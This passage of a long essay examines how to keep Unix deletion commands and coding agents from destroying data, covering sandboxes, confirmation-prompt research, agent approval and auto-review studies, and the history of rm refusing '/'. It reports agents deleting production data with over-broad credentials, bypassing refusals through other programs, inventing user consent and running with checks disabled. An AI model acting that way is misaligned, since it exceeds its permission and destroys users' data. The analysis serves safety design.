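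An agent is hard to confine when its task requires live data. To repair that data, it needs permission to write to it, and permission to correct a row is often enough to ruin the row. An empty temporary database also hides some failures. For example, adding a required column succeeds on an empty table but can fail on one with existing rows, because they have no value for the new column. Sundarani therefore says a person must still review the change with the live data in mind.

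A sandbox also doesn't protect remote data if the agent inside it has a powerful credential. Zenity, a security company, reports that the token an agent used in the PocketOS deletion had authority over everything its hosting service offered and wasn't limited to one environment. Broad credentials are common because they are convenient. Madden calls it bad practice to give an agent the production password but adds that "lots of us do it anyway".

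Another objection is the cost of isolation. *Bash Was a Happy Accident* (2026) points out that the shell doesn't isolate users from one another. If a hundred people run agents on one server, one person's agent can read another's files, and a separate container or virtual machine for each is expensive. The agents do have this access when they share a single Unix account. Separate accounts are much cheaper than containers or virtual machines and would keep most of the files apart, though each agent could still destroy everything its own user owns.

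### Unix commands already suit agents

Several writers think agents vindicate Unix's original design. Vivek Haldar's essay *Unix Was a Love Letter to Agents* describes a language model as the user Unix was made for, since it reads documentation, plans in words and combines small operations into larger ones. Companies trained models partly on the manuals and books that Unix programmers wrote, so an agent starts out knowing the commands. *CLIs are the New AI Interfaces* argues that an agent can learn a tool from its `--help` text when needed, so it doesn't need fifty separate function descriptions in advance.

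Researchers have built on the same idea. Piskala (2026), in *From "Everything is a File" to "Files Are All You Need"*, argues that Unix handled many kinds of device by giving them all a file interface, and that agents benefit from a similar simplification because they can work with files and code instead of a special tool for every service. *Interpretable Context Methodology* (2026) applies McIlroy's 1978 principles to jobs that agents do in stages, so that people can inspect or replace one stage without changing the others.

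In *Quine* (2026), the agent is an ordinary Unix process. It reads standard input, writes standard output, reports success or failure through its exit status and starts further agents as child processes. If a tool several levels down prompted for confirmation, the prompt would normally reach another program. McIlroy warned about this situation, and Arcjet's engineers rejected interactive prompts for much the same reason.

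Silence also has a new justification. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Users typically pay for each token. Poehnelt writes that irrelevant output costs money and reduces agents' capacity to reason. A command that deletes 5,000 files and prints a ten-token line for each would produce 50,000 tokens, a quarter of the 200,000-token limit that Piskala mentions for one of Anthropic's systems. The same output would have taken a long time to print on the slow teletypes of 1969. But this is a reason to avoid only long reports. "Deleted 5 files" takes a few tokens, and it would let an agent that meant to delete two files notice the mistake.

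The best evidence for this view is a trial that Phil Schmid describes in *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*. He reports that after he removed every tool except the shell and a media viewer, the agent completed about as many tasks as before, with fewer separate steps between tools. The agent could therefore do its work with plain commands, but completion rates don't measure whether it damaged anything along the way.

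Most of these arguments are about combining programs, and they don't by themselves show that `rm` should delete without asking. Bastian Rieck's *LLMs Are Proof That Unix Won* comes closest to that conclusion. Rieck praises the designers of Unix for seeing that it is futile to guess what users will do or to force them down one path. He also admits that the analogy between language models and Unix tools has large holes, and his own example shows one of them.

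Rieck had written a pipeline that finds web addresses in a project's Python files and counts the sites they belong to. He asked a language model for the same thing, and it produced a competent pipeline. His version skipped hidden directories, as programmers usually want when they search code, but the model's version included them because the request didn't say to skip them. In a search, the difference adds a few unwanted lines. If the pipeline had ended in `xargs rm`, it would have deleted files that the user never thought of. The model used the commands well, but it lacked information about the user's wishes that knowledge of Unix can't supply.

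The complaint that prompts stall agents is sound, but it applies only to protections that wait for an answer. `git clean` without a flag and an Arcjet command without `--confirm` both exit immediately with an error that an agent can read and respond to. An agent could also protect itself with the silent tools it has, for instance by running `echo rm paper *` before every deletion, which few people would keep doing. Unix's design leaves it entirely to agents whether they do this without being told to.

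The agent's own software may also ask the user to approve each command. *Bash Was a Happy Accident* claims that most developers choose the dangerous option because approving forty commands in a session is unbearable. If that is right, constant prompts can protect users less than occasional ones.

### What would count against each view

| View | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Tools should stop trusting the caller | agents that meet a refusal usually get the same result through another program |
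| Agents and people should get different defaults | agents often supply consent that no user gave, or users approve most of the resets they didn't intend |
| Confine the operator | most losses involve data that the agent had to be able to change for its task |
| Unix commands already suit agents | agents complete as many tasks with tools that refuse at first, and destroy less |

Prisma 8 provides a natural test of Madden's claim, but only if someone compares how many databases agents empty, by any route, in projects that have moved to the new version and in similar projects that haven't. Counting only resets through Prisma wouldn't test the claim, because those should fall to zero now that the command no longer exists.

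Evidence about consent would have to come from transcripts of agents' sessions, because a tool's log contains only the flag or variable. For each reset that went ahead, a researcher would check whether the user had said yes and had understood which database would be reset. If agents often invented consent, that would count against both Prisma's variable and Arcjet's `--confirm`. Users approving resets they didn't want would be a problem for any design that relies on asking them, whoever issues the command.

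The Unix view is the easiest to test by experiment. A researcher could give the same model the same tasks twice, once with standard `rm` and once with a version that lists the files and exits with an error until it receives a flag. Some directories would contain files that the task gives no reason to delete. The share of tasks completed, which is Schmid's kind of measurement, would show how much the refusal hinders the model, and the number of missing files would show how much it protects the user. The experiment would need repeating with each new model, because a model that checks before deleting might not benefit from the refusal even if its predecessor did.

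## Whether confirmation prompts prevent mistakes

The programmers who argued about `rm` in 1988 disagreed over how people answer prompts. Mumaugh, whose group had added a confirmation prompt to its shell, wrote that some colleagues answered yes out of habit until they confirmed a deletion by mistake. Chambers found that prompts only took up his time. Neither had counted how people answered, but Microsoft, browser makers and the companies that sell coding agents have since counted many answers, although few of the prompts were about deleting files.

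### Why a routine question gets a routine answer

Norman's *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), later retitled *The Design of Everyday Things*, gives an example of a confirmation prompt failing to prevent a mistake. A user tells a computer to delete a file called "My-most-important-work". The computer asks twice whether the user is sure, and the user says yes both times, then realizes after the file is gone that it was the wrong one. Norman explained that the user was confirming the action, not the file. People who type a delete command do want to delete something, so they can truthfully answer yes to the question as they understand it, even if they chose the wrong file name before the question appeared.

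Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, argued in *The Humane Interface* (2000) that people can give conscious attention to only one thing at a time, and that whatever they do repeatedly becomes automatic whether they want it to or not. Someone who deletes files all day and answers yes each time soon types the command and the answer as one action while thinking about the next job. Raskin concluded that any confirmation with a fixed answer soon becomes useless. Psychologists use the term habituation for the loss of response to something repeated.

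Norman's explanation applies even to the first prompt a person sees. Raskin's depends on repetition, so researchers can test it by checking whether people catch fewer errors as they answer more prompts.

After a stray space, `rm -i` does better than the prompt in Norman's example, because it asks about files the user never had in mind, and the surprise may be enough to stop them. But suppose a directory holds forty files called `draft.1` to `draft.40` and one called `thesis.txt`, and the user types `rm -i draft *` instead of `rm -i draft*`. The shell sorts the names, so the user correctly answers yes forty times before `rm` asks about `thesis.txt`. And if the user has chosen the wrong file by mistake, rather than through a slip like the stray space, the prompt shows the name they expected, and reading it carefully won't help.

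A designer could keep the answer from becoming automatic by changing it each time, for example by asking people to type a particular word from the message. Raskin's son Aza, also an interface designer, rejected this in a 2007 essay because people then concentrate on the puzzle instead of on what they are about to lose. His objection mostly doesn't apply when people have to type the name of the database they are deleting, because the answer is the name of what they would lose. Both Raskins preferred undo, as Lesk had in 1981.

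### Nine approvals in ten on Windows Vista

Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007, included a feature called User Account Control. Whenever a program tried to change the system, such as by installing software or turning off the firewall, Windows switched to a protected screen that other programs could not imitate and asked the user to approve. The prompt was hard to miss and widely disliked. Microsoft published its own measurements of the feature in a blog post by Ben Fathi, its vice president for core operating system development. *Microsoft Promises To Improve UAC in Windows 7* (Torrens, 2008) dates the post to 8 October.

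Fathi's *User Account Control* reports that home users with administrator rights approved 89% of prompts in Vista, and 91% after its first major update, Service Pack 1. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing the prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one. Fathi wrote that Microsoft worried that people were answering out of habit, and acknowledged that many would call this entirely predictable.

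The approval rate is weaker evidence that people approve out of habit than it looks. Most people probably saw the prompt just after starting an installer themselves, when approving was correct. If 2% of prompts came from something unwanted, a user who judged every prompt correctly would approve 98%, while one who paid no attention and clicked "cancel" at random one time in eleven would approve 91%. An approval rate can't distinguish between these users because it doesn't show which prompts they refused. The laboratory result is better evidence, since someone who can't explain why a question appeared is in a poor position to answer it.

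Vista also provides rough evidence on whether people think more about prompts when they see fewer of them. In the first months, half of all sessions (from logging on to logging off, or 24 hours) included at least one prompt. By Service Pack 1 the share had fallen to a third, yet approvals went up slightly. This is weak evidence against the idea that reducing the number of prompts is enough, since a prompt in every third session is still routine and the mix of prompts had also changed.

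Software companies caused the change in the mix. The number of different programs and tasks that triggered the prompt fell from 775,312 early on to 168,149 by August 2008. Fathi acknowledged that part of the fall probably came from people installing less as their machines aged, but he gave most of the credit to companies for rewriting programs that had never needed administrator rights. The prompt put pressure on the developers whose programs triggered it, whether or not it improved users' decisions.

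The Vista figures make it plausible that people also approve `rm` deletions by reflex, but they don't measure how often. One user told Microsoft that they disliked being asked whether they wanted to do "what I just told the computer to do". This is almost exactly Chambers's complaint, and it applies better to deletion than to Vista. Vista's prompt could reveal something the user didn't know, such as a virus trying to change the system, whereas `rm -i` mostly repeats a command typed a second earlier. But people know their own files much better than they know drivers and system settings, so they are better able to notice a wrong name if they read it.

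Microsoft reduced the number of prompts in Windows 7 and reworded them. Ordinary users could install updates from Windows Update or pair a Bluetooth device without seeing a prompt, according to Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control*, and Computerworld reported that Microsoft had promised 29% fewer prompts. In Microsoft's tests of new designs, 83% of participants could explain why the prompt had appeared, up from 13%. However, users who understand a prompt may still answer it incorrectly.

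### Browser warnings that people obey

Warnings in web browsers are the best evidence against giving up on prompts. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland*, used measurements that Firefox and Chrome collect from their users to observe more than 25 million warnings in ordinary use. They counted how often people continued to the site anyway. Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings* gives the rates for both browsers:

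| Warning | Continued in Firefox | Continued in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site is known for malware or phishing | 10% | 25% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity (an SSL warning) | 33% | 70% |

Most people turned back in three of the four cases. Akhawe and Felt concluded that warnings can work in practice and that designers should not give up on informing users.

In the table, people ignored SSL warnings far more often than malware warnings in both browsers. An expired certificate on a harmless site triggers the same SSL warning as an attack, so people have good reason to learn that the warning is usually a false alarm. A prompt before every deletion has this problem to a greater degree, because nearly all deletions are intended.

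Twice as many people continued past Chrome's SSL warning as past Firefox's. Chrome needed one click to continue and Firefox needed several. Firefox also normally remembered sites the user had accepted, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings. But the two browsers had different users, so the comparison couldn't show how much the design mattered. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that the researchers advised designers to limit the number of alerts people see.

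In an experiment published in 2014, Felt and colleagues at Google showed Chrome users six variants of the SSL warning, including one modelled on Firefox's, and recorded about 130,000 responses. The Firefox design closed some, but not all, of the gap between the two browsers in how often users ignored the warning. In 2015 they reported on a new warning, written to be easier to understand. Most people still didn't understand it, which they called a failure, but nearly 30% more users turned back. The researchers credited the layout, which made the safe choice a prominent button and put the option to proceed behind a small link.

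So design can change what people do even when it doesn't change what they know. This is useful for browsers, where turning back is nearly always harmless. But people who run `rm` usually do want the file gone, so making "no" easier would obstruct hundreds of correct deletions to stop one wrong one. `rm -i` already treats anything except a clear yes as a refusal, and experienced users learn to type `y`. The browser approach does suit cases where the tool has some reason to suspect an error, such as a file name that doesn't exist or an unusually long list of files.

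Browser warnings also give people new information about a page they have only a mild wish to see. Someone who types `rm` has already decided to delete something, and the confirmation prompt seldom adds anything they didn't know.

### How many people ask for `rm -i`

If prompts only wasted experts' time, few experts would turn them on. The largest study of this is *An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization* (2020), for which Schröder and Cito collected configuration files from GitHub over two and a half weeks around the start of 2020. After removing identical copies, they extracted 2,204,199 aliases from 138,112 projects, most of which were personal collections of settings.

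About 14% of the aliases gave an existing command new defaults. For most commands, people wanted color or more readable output. For `rm`, `cp`, `mv` and `ln`, which creates links to files, most of the new defaults turned on confirmation prompts with `-i` or a variation of it.

They were a minority, however. `rm` appears in 26,131 of the aliases, including ones that delete temporary files. Even if each of these came from a different project and turned on `-i`, fewer than one project in five would have a protected `rm`, and the true share must be lower. One alias that the researchers found, `whoops`, did the opposite. It discarded all uncommitted changes to tracked files and then ran `git clean -df`, so typing one word supplied the `-f` flag that `git clean` requires before it will delete anything.

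There are other reasons to treat the figures with care. People who publish their settings are probably more expert than most users, and anyone content with plain `rm` doesn't show up in the data. Schröder and Cito also warn that some people paste in aliases without knowing what they do, and that some systems and add-on packages come with aliases already set. An MIT course handout, for example, teaches students to alias all three commands to `-i` because people otherwise forget to type it. Removing identical files from the data doesn't remove an alias that students have added to their own files.

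This is the only one of these studies about deletion at the command line, but it measures what people want rather than what protects them. An alias can remain in a settings file for years after its owner has started typing `y` without looking. Users can also bypass it easily. If an alias turns `rm` into `rm -i` and the user types `rm -f draft`, the `-f` overrides the earlier `-i` and no prompt appears.

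Schröder and Cito conclude, more modestly, that experts feel the same frustrations as amateurs when they type commands by hand. They consider the silent default, which assumes that the user typed the command without mistakes, much more useful in a script. This weakens Gwyn's view that prompts are for novices, since some of the good programmers he had in mind evidently want them.

### What people approve for coding agents

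With a coding agent, the old question comes up much more often, because the agent may want to run hundreds of commands in a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both are higher than Vista's 91%.

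The objection to reading much into Vista's rate applies here too, and OpenAI has published numbers that show how strongly. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a typical 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, Codex. The agent ran 9,280 of them inside its sandbox. The remaining 720 would each have interrupted a person under the ordinary rules. Instead, a second AI system reviewed them, approved 713 and refused 7. If that reviewer was about right, then a perfectly careful person would have approved 99% of the requests, and Claude Code's 97% would be no sign of carelessness. (OpenAI's approval rate of 99.1% belongs to the automatic reviewer, so it shows nothing about people's attention.)

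To measure whether people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. After the testers had worked through some ordinary prompts, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered fifty or more prompts.

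The decline matches Raskin's prediction, but it isn't conclusive evidence for it, because Anthropic doesn't state whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and people who get through fifty prompts may be hastier to begin with. Five out of six testers approved a dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts that session. Either they had brought the habit from their usual work or, as Norman argued, a person who has decided to let a job proceed doesn't examine each object.

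Anthropic had a clear interest in the result, because it ran the study to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check called auto mode, which it was about to make the default. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding their approval to the check would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with nothing of their own at risk. People probably take more care with their own files, so 13.6% could be too low for real use, but the true rate would have to be several times higher before prompts looked like a reliable safeguard.

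Anthropic's engineers were more cautious in March. They tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it let 17% through. They wrote that the change was arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully, though the August figures suggest that few people do.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans appear rarely, are written in ordinary language and cover choices that users care about. The rejections show that these users don't approve everything put in front of them, but many were presumably matters of taste, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often people catch bad plans.

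#### When people turn the prompts off

Prompts can also fail by driving people to disable them. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in its data started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking, and most of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python. Such a program can delete anything the user can. Trębacz and colleagues saw the same rules among OpenAI's staff, including one that always allowed the agent to start another copy of itself with every check disabled.

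*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched to automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode". In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt displayed a command but not what it would do to the files. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for instance, approves whatever is in the script. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how many losses prompts prevented. They do show that turning prompts off contributed to more of these cases than approving uninformative ones.

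People may have better reasons than laziness for paying little attention to prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary review its approval requests less closely. If so, the approval rate exaggerates the danger, because some of their attention has gone to watching the output. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against taking a long run of approvals as a sign that the user has come to trust the agent, since it may just reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Under either explanation, a tool would be wrong to treat a yes as proof of informed consent.

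### Two hundred prompts or one

An illustrative calculation shows why the number of prompts matters more than their wording. The figures are invented, although the catch rates are in the range of the studies above. Suppose someone makes 200 deletions a week for 50 weeks, and one deletion a week is an error, making 50 errors to catch in the year. Answering a prompt out of habit takes 3 seconds and catches 5% of errors, while reading it properly takes 15 seconds and catches 80%.

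| When the tool asks | How people answer | Time spent in a year | Errors caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before all 200 deletions | by habit | 8 hours 20 minutes | 2 or 3 |
| before all 200 deletions | after reading each prompt | 41 hours 40 minutes | 40 |
| once a week, before the error | after reading it | 12½ minutes | 40 |
| five times a week, reaching half the errors | after reading each prompt | 1 hour 2½ minutes | 20 |

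Designers who add a prompt hope for the result in the second row, but the testers' results suggest that they get something closer to the first. In the first row, users spend 3 hours 20 minutes answering prompts for each error caught. That is worthwhile if the average error destroys a day's work but not if it destroys ten minutes' work, so Mumaugh and Chambers could both have been right about their own losses.

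The third row overstates the benefit of prompting rarely, because it assumes the tool knows which deletion is the error, and such a tool could refuse the deletion without asking. The last row is more realistic because the tool guesses from something it can detect, such as a wildcard that matches many files. It misses half the errors and interrupts four or five correct deletions a week, but it still catches about eight times as many errors as a tool that prompts for every deletion, in an eighth of the time. With these numbers, a tool that prompted for only one error in sixteen would catch as many as one that prompted every time.

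This conclusion depends on people reading the rare prompt. The browser figures support that assumption for warnings that usually mean trouble. Prompts can become less frequent without becoming rare, as they did with Vista's service pack. If a prompt appears five times a week and is a false alarm nine times out of ten, people may go back to confirming it out of habit, and the 80% catch rate would fall. The conclusion would survive a large drop, though, because the rare prompt would remain ahead until people caught barely one in ten of the errors it displayed.

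The tool's guess is therefore the difficult part, and a fixed rating for each command, like PowerShell's, is a poor guess because it doesn't depend on which files are at stake. Some better signals are easy to compute: how many files the command would delete, whether any named file is missing, and whether another copy exists. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts for agents' actions should show whether the user can recover from them. A tool with that information could also skip the prompt whenever recovery is possible.

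Sandboxes achieve a similar result in a different way. Of OpenAI's 10,000 actions, 9,280 needed no question because of the sandbox. The automatic reviewer handled 717 of the rest, either by approving the action or by sending the agent to find a safer way, which left three questions for a person.

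## Disputes over changing a default, from rm to systemd

Few commands are more likely to be a mistake than `rm -rf /`, which erases the whole system without asking for confirmation when an administrator runs it. A warning about it would rarely be a false alarm, so people would be more likely to pay attention. When Sun Microsystems, which made the Solaris version of Unix, changed `rm` to refuse the command, its engineers still had to persuade a standards committee. FreeBSD's developers quarrelled in public over a similar change. Opponents mostly argued that scripts relied on the old behavior, that somebody had a good use for the command, or that refusing it would prevent only one of many ways to do the same damage.

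### How Sun got its refusal into the standard

Around 2002, Sun engineers were exchanging horror stories about `rm -rf /` when one of them, Bryan Cantrill, asked why they didn't fix `rm`. Beck (2004), in *Slash is Safe*, recalls that the change was trivial to code but hard to reconcile with the standard.

Cantrill's own story was about a script, not a command someone typed. Bob Proulx retold it years later in a discussion of a GNU bug report (Swinford (2021), in *Bug*). The script ran `rm -rf $1/$2`, where `$1` and `$2` are the caller's first and second arguments, without checking that the caller had supplied them.

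| The caller supplies | `rm` receives | What it deletes |
|---|---|---|
| `/srv` and `old` | `/srv/old` | the intended folder |
| `/srv` only | `/srv/` | everything in `/srv` |
| nothing | `/` | the whole system |

A refusal to delete `/` stops only the last of these, which is also the worst.

Solaris included a second copy of `rm` for users who wanted strict conformity to the standard, and one reviewer asked Beck to change that copy too. At the time, the standard let `rm` reject only `.` and `..` outright. In March 2003 Beck asked the committee behind POSIX to add `/`, arguing that nobody could plausibly want the result of removing it. He expected easy approval, but more than one member replied that the standard was fine and that `/` deserved no special treatment.

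A technicality finally persuaded the committee. Deleting `/` recursively eventually means trying to delete the current directory and its parent, which the standard already forbade, so an `rm` that refused at the start would only be applying an existing rule earlier. "Amazingly, they bought that!" Beck wrote. The committee accepted the change in May 2003 for a later revision, and it appeared in the 2008 edition.

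The argument that persuaded the committee also applies to commands the standard allows. If someone working in `/home/ana/papers` types `rm -r /home`, the command will also try to delete the current directory and its parent, and the standard has no rule against that. The argument therefore doesn't help decide which other commands should be refused. Beck's original reason, that no one wants the outcome, is a much better guide, although it didn't persuade the committee.

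### FreeBSD's quarrel of October 2004

Beck published his account on 1 October 2004. A day later, Keramidas (2004), in *Protection from the dreaded "rm -fr /"*, posted a patch that added the refusal to FreeBSD, a free version of Unix. The patch compared each argument with the text `/` and stopped before deleting anything if one matched.

When someone asked who would ever expect `rm -rf /` to succeed, Warner Losh, a FreeBSD developer, answered "I would" (Losh (2004), in the same thread). His example was a chroot, a directory that a program treats as if it were the root of the file system. Inside a chroot, `rm -rf /` deletes only that directory's contents, which is why Keramidas could safely test his patch in one. The command is therefore a reasonable way to clear out an unneeded chroot, but it is easy to replace, because the same person can leave the chroot and delete the directory by name.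 Losh then argued that `rm` could run from outside while treating the chroot as its root. Dag-Erling Smørgrav told him that this was wrong, and Losh acknowledged that he had been confused.

Murray (2004) had a broader objection, that there were too many special cases for `rm` to catch. He gave the example of `cd / ; rm -rf foo/ *`, in which a stray space after `foo/` again empties the root directory, and the new check would not notice. Another contributor to *Protection from the dreaded "rm -fr /"* had suffered from a similar gap. He had scheduled a job with two lines:

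```
cd /path/to/directory/with/temporary/files
rm -fr *
```

Another administrator removed the directory, so the `cd` failed, the job stayed in `/`, and `rm` deleted everything there. The system crashed. He restored it from backup, and a few days later it crashed again, evidently because the same job had run again. He still opposed the patch as an ad hoc feature for an edge case, and asked whether the next step would be to forbid `rm -fr *` in the root directory. Christos Zoulas asked nearly the same question on a NetBSD mailing list that week. In *forbidding rm -rf /*, greywolf (2004) called Sun's reason for the change mind-numbingly stupid.

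They were right about the gap, but, as with O'Keefe's loops, a check that stops some accidents is useful even if it misses others. The man with the scheduled job needed `cd … && rm -fr *`, which runs the deletion only if the `cd` succeeds, and he could have used it alongside the refusal.

Smørgrav added a version of the patch to FreeBSD on 4 October, with a log message about finding out how flame-proof his underwear was. Less than half an hour later, Laier (2004), in *cvs commit*, quoted the project's guide on why good log messages matter. He added that if the discussion had produced any consensus, it was that an environment variable should control such checks. Losh called the refusal "insane behavior" and the commit rude, and asked Smørgrav to withdraw it. Smørgrav declined because he thought the rude thing was how people had treated Keramidas for proposing a reasonable change that the standards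 body supported. He told Losh to come back in three days and see if he still cared.

Losh's technical objection was better than his angry one. Smørgrav's version of `rm` printed a warning, dropped `/` from the list of names it was given and deleted everything else. Losh argued that `rm` should stop altogether, because a `/` on the list is a sign that something has gone wrong and the other names may be wrong too. Suppose a programmer means to type `rm -rf /tmp/junk` but types `rm -rf / tmp/junk`, in a project that has its own `tmp/junk`. Smørgrav's version would refuse to delete `/` but would still delete the project's folder. Keramidas's original patch would have stopped before deleting the folder. POSIX later settled on the weaker rule, under which `rm` skips the offending name and carries on with the rest.

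By that evening Smørgrav had disabled the check when `POSIXLY_CORRECT` was set, a variable that requests strictly standard behavior, because the published standard did not yet permit the refusal. By 2015 the standard required the refusal, so bapt removed the exception in *Protecting against rm -rf / is now POSIXLY_CORRECT per posix 1003.1*, with Losh's approval as reviewer.

The quarrel also led Matthew Dillon of DragonFly BSD, which had split from FreeBSD, to add an `-I` option that asks for confirmation once for the whole command, as GNU's `rm -I` does now. Sonnenberger (2004), in *cvs commit*, much preferred it to special treatment for `/`. The option covers Murray's stray space, which the refusal doesn't, but people have to choose to use it, while the refusal works by default.

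### GNU makes the refusal its default

GNU's `rm`, which most Linux systems use, had offered the refusal as an option, `--preserve-root`, since November 2003, with a warning in its manual that the option might become the default. On 31 August 2006, Eggert (2006), in *coreutils 'rm /' incompatibility with 2006-06-30 draft POSIX*, pointed out that the draft standard now required the refusal. He called it "traditional" behavior, although Sun had introduced it only a few years earlier. Jim Meyering, who maintained coreutils, the GNU package that contains `rm`, agreed the next day and thought the release schedule made it a good time for the change (Meyering, 2006, in the same thread). Eggert installed the change on 2 September.

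The announcement of version 6.2, dated 18 September 2006, lists the new default under changes in behavior (Meyering (2006), in *coreutils-6.2 released*), though some later accounts give version 6.4 as the first to have it. Meyering labelled 6.2 a "stable candidate" and planned a stable 6.3 to follow, which may be why those accounts give a later number.

The work was larger than Eggert had expected. He found that GNU's `rm` also wrongly accepted `./` and `../`, and to avoid slowing the program down he had to change much of the code that removes files. He also rewrote the manual in his patch. It had asked anyone who knew of a legitimate use for `rm -rf /` to write to the GNU bug list, and Losh's chroot would have been such a use.

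Eggert did not extend the new default to `chmod`, `chown` and `chgrp`, which change the permissions, owner and group of files. According to the GNU manual, these commands are arguably more dangerous than `rm` when run recursively on `/`, because they work much faster and can damage more files before an alert user interrupts them. They leave the contents of files intact, but a system may not run if every file belongs to the wrong user. By default they still run recursively on `/` because "Tradition and POSIX" require it, so users who want protection must add `--preserve-root` to each command or define an alias.

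The same standard thus hindered Sun's refusal in 2003, but its next draft was the reason for GNU's in 2006. It has kept `chmod` unprotected ever since. Beck had asked for an exception for `rm`, and nobody seems to have won one for the other commands. This difference in protection doesn't follow from how much harm each command does.

### A missing semicolon in Ubuntu

Ubuntu, a version of Linux aimed partly at newcomers, was still shipping the old behavior in 2007, in its releases 7.04 and 7.10. A user reported this as a bug in Launchpad's *rm does not preserve root by default*. The best evidence in the thread came from Mark, who had used Linux for more than ten years and was writing semi-anonymously out of embarrassment. He had meant to type this line, which stores a folder's path under the name `f` and then deletes the folder:

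```
f=/path/to/somedir; rm -rf $f/
```

He left out the semicolon:

```
f=/path/to/somedir rm -rf $f/
```

The first line contains two commands. The shell stores the path in `f`, then replaces `$f` with the path and runs `rm`, which deletes `/path/to/somedir/`. Without the semicolon, there is only one command. An assignment placed directly before a command sets the variable in that command's environment, not in the shell. But the shell replaces `$f` before `rm` starts, when the shell's own `f` is still empty. So `$f/` becomes `/`, and `rm` receives the instruction that Sun had blocked.

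Mark suggested checking this safely by putting `echo` in front of `rm`. If `f` is empty, `f=/home/user echo rm -rf $f/` prints `rm -rf /`. But the user would have had to suspect the line before trying a dry run. More knowledge might have helped him, but the line looks right, and he had a decade of experience.

Other users were unconvinced. Luciano Montanaro asked whether the next step would be to patch `dd`, a tool that copies raw data, so that it could not wipe a disk. Andrew Hohenstein argued that a newcomer who pastes `rm -rf /` from a forum will just as readily paste a version with `--no-preserve-root`. He said that Windows users had learned to click away every warning, and that anyone who fails to proofread a destructive command deserves the result. He added that neither he nor anyone he knew had ever run `rm -rf /` by accident.

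He is right about pasted commands, since the refusal does little against a malicious stranger. His other arguments fit this case poorly. He was attacking prompts, but here the command refuses outright instead of asking for confirmation. People also can't get into the habit of overriding a message they see once in ten years. He claimed that without `-f` the command already asks about every deletion, but it normally asks only about write-protected files. And Matthew Wiener, in the *Handbook*, had a similarly clean record before he lost a file by mistake.

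Adam Porter replied that seat belts don't persuade drivers that they can safely aim at a cliff. Another supporter in the Launchpad thread made the most precise case for the change, arguing that nobody should be able to accidentally trigger a dangerous command that has no sensible purpose. This condition is much narrower than a general demand for safer software, and it is also an answer to Montanaro, because people often use `dd` to wipe disks.

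The argument had no effect. A volunteer had found that Ubuntu 8.10 picked up the new default with a newer version of GNU's tools, and had closed the report before Hohenstein objected in April 2009. Two GNU developers had decided on that default over three days in 2006.

### What the refusal misses

The check tests the names `rm` receives, so it fails whenever the shell has expanded `/*` into a list of the root directory's contents.

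| Command | What `rm` receives | What GNU's `rm` does |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf $f/`, with `f` empty | `/` | refuses |
| `rm -rf //` | `//` | refuses |
| `rm -rf $f/*`, with `f` empty | `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home` and so on | deletes them all |
| `cd / && rm -rf *` | `bin`, `etc`, `home` and so on | deletes them all |
| `rm -rf ~ /bin` | the user's home directory and `/bin` | deletes both, if permissions allow |

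If Mark had written `$f/*` instead of `$f/`, his line would have destroyed his system even under the new default. Many people write `$f/*` because it leaves the folder in place.

In 2021 Swinford reported to GNU that `rm -rf /*/*` still deletes nearly everything. Eggert closed the report because `rm` had followed its specification. Proulx agreed, comparing the command to riding a bicycle into a lake, which isn't a defect in the bicycle. He distinguished it from Cantrill's script, in which empty variables had produced the `/`, and called `/*/*` a usage error. The distinction is weak, because a script that runs `rm -rf $1/$2/*` with both variables empty also makes `rm` act on the contents of `/`.

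The better reason for GNU's decision is that `rm` cannot reliably detect the mistake. The shell expands `/*` before `rm` runs, so `rm` receives `/bin` and `/etc` as ordinary names, and a check would need a rule about how many top-level directories are too many. The shell can more easily detect the asterisk. The zsh shell asks for confirmation before it runs `rm *`, much as Dhesi suggested in 1988, but only when a person is typing. In a script, the author can write `${f:?}` instead of `$f`, which makes the shell stop with an error if `f` is empty. This works with any command, including `chmod`, but the author has to remember to use it.

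A list of protected paths would close some of the gaps. In 2007, members of a New York BSD users' group discussed a patch that made `rm` read such a list from a file before deleting anything, so that it could catch `rm -rf ~ /bin` typed instead of `rm -rf ~/bin` (Boeger 2007, *Safety Expansion for FreeBSD rm(1)*). The member who brought it up was "on the fence" about it. Neither POSIX nor GNU's `rm` protects home directories, which for most people hold the only files they can't reinstall.

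### The users who lost `rm -rf dir/.`

When `rm` began refusing names ending in `.`, some people lost a command they used regularly. In *rm broken by POSIX*, a post to an openSUSE mailing list, Walsh wrote that `rm -fr dir/.` had been the safest way to empty a directory without deleting it, and that she had used the command all the time on directories of temporary files. Keeping the directory matters when other programs rely on it or it has special permissions. The obvious alternative, `rm -rf dir/*`, leaves behind files whose names begin with a dot.

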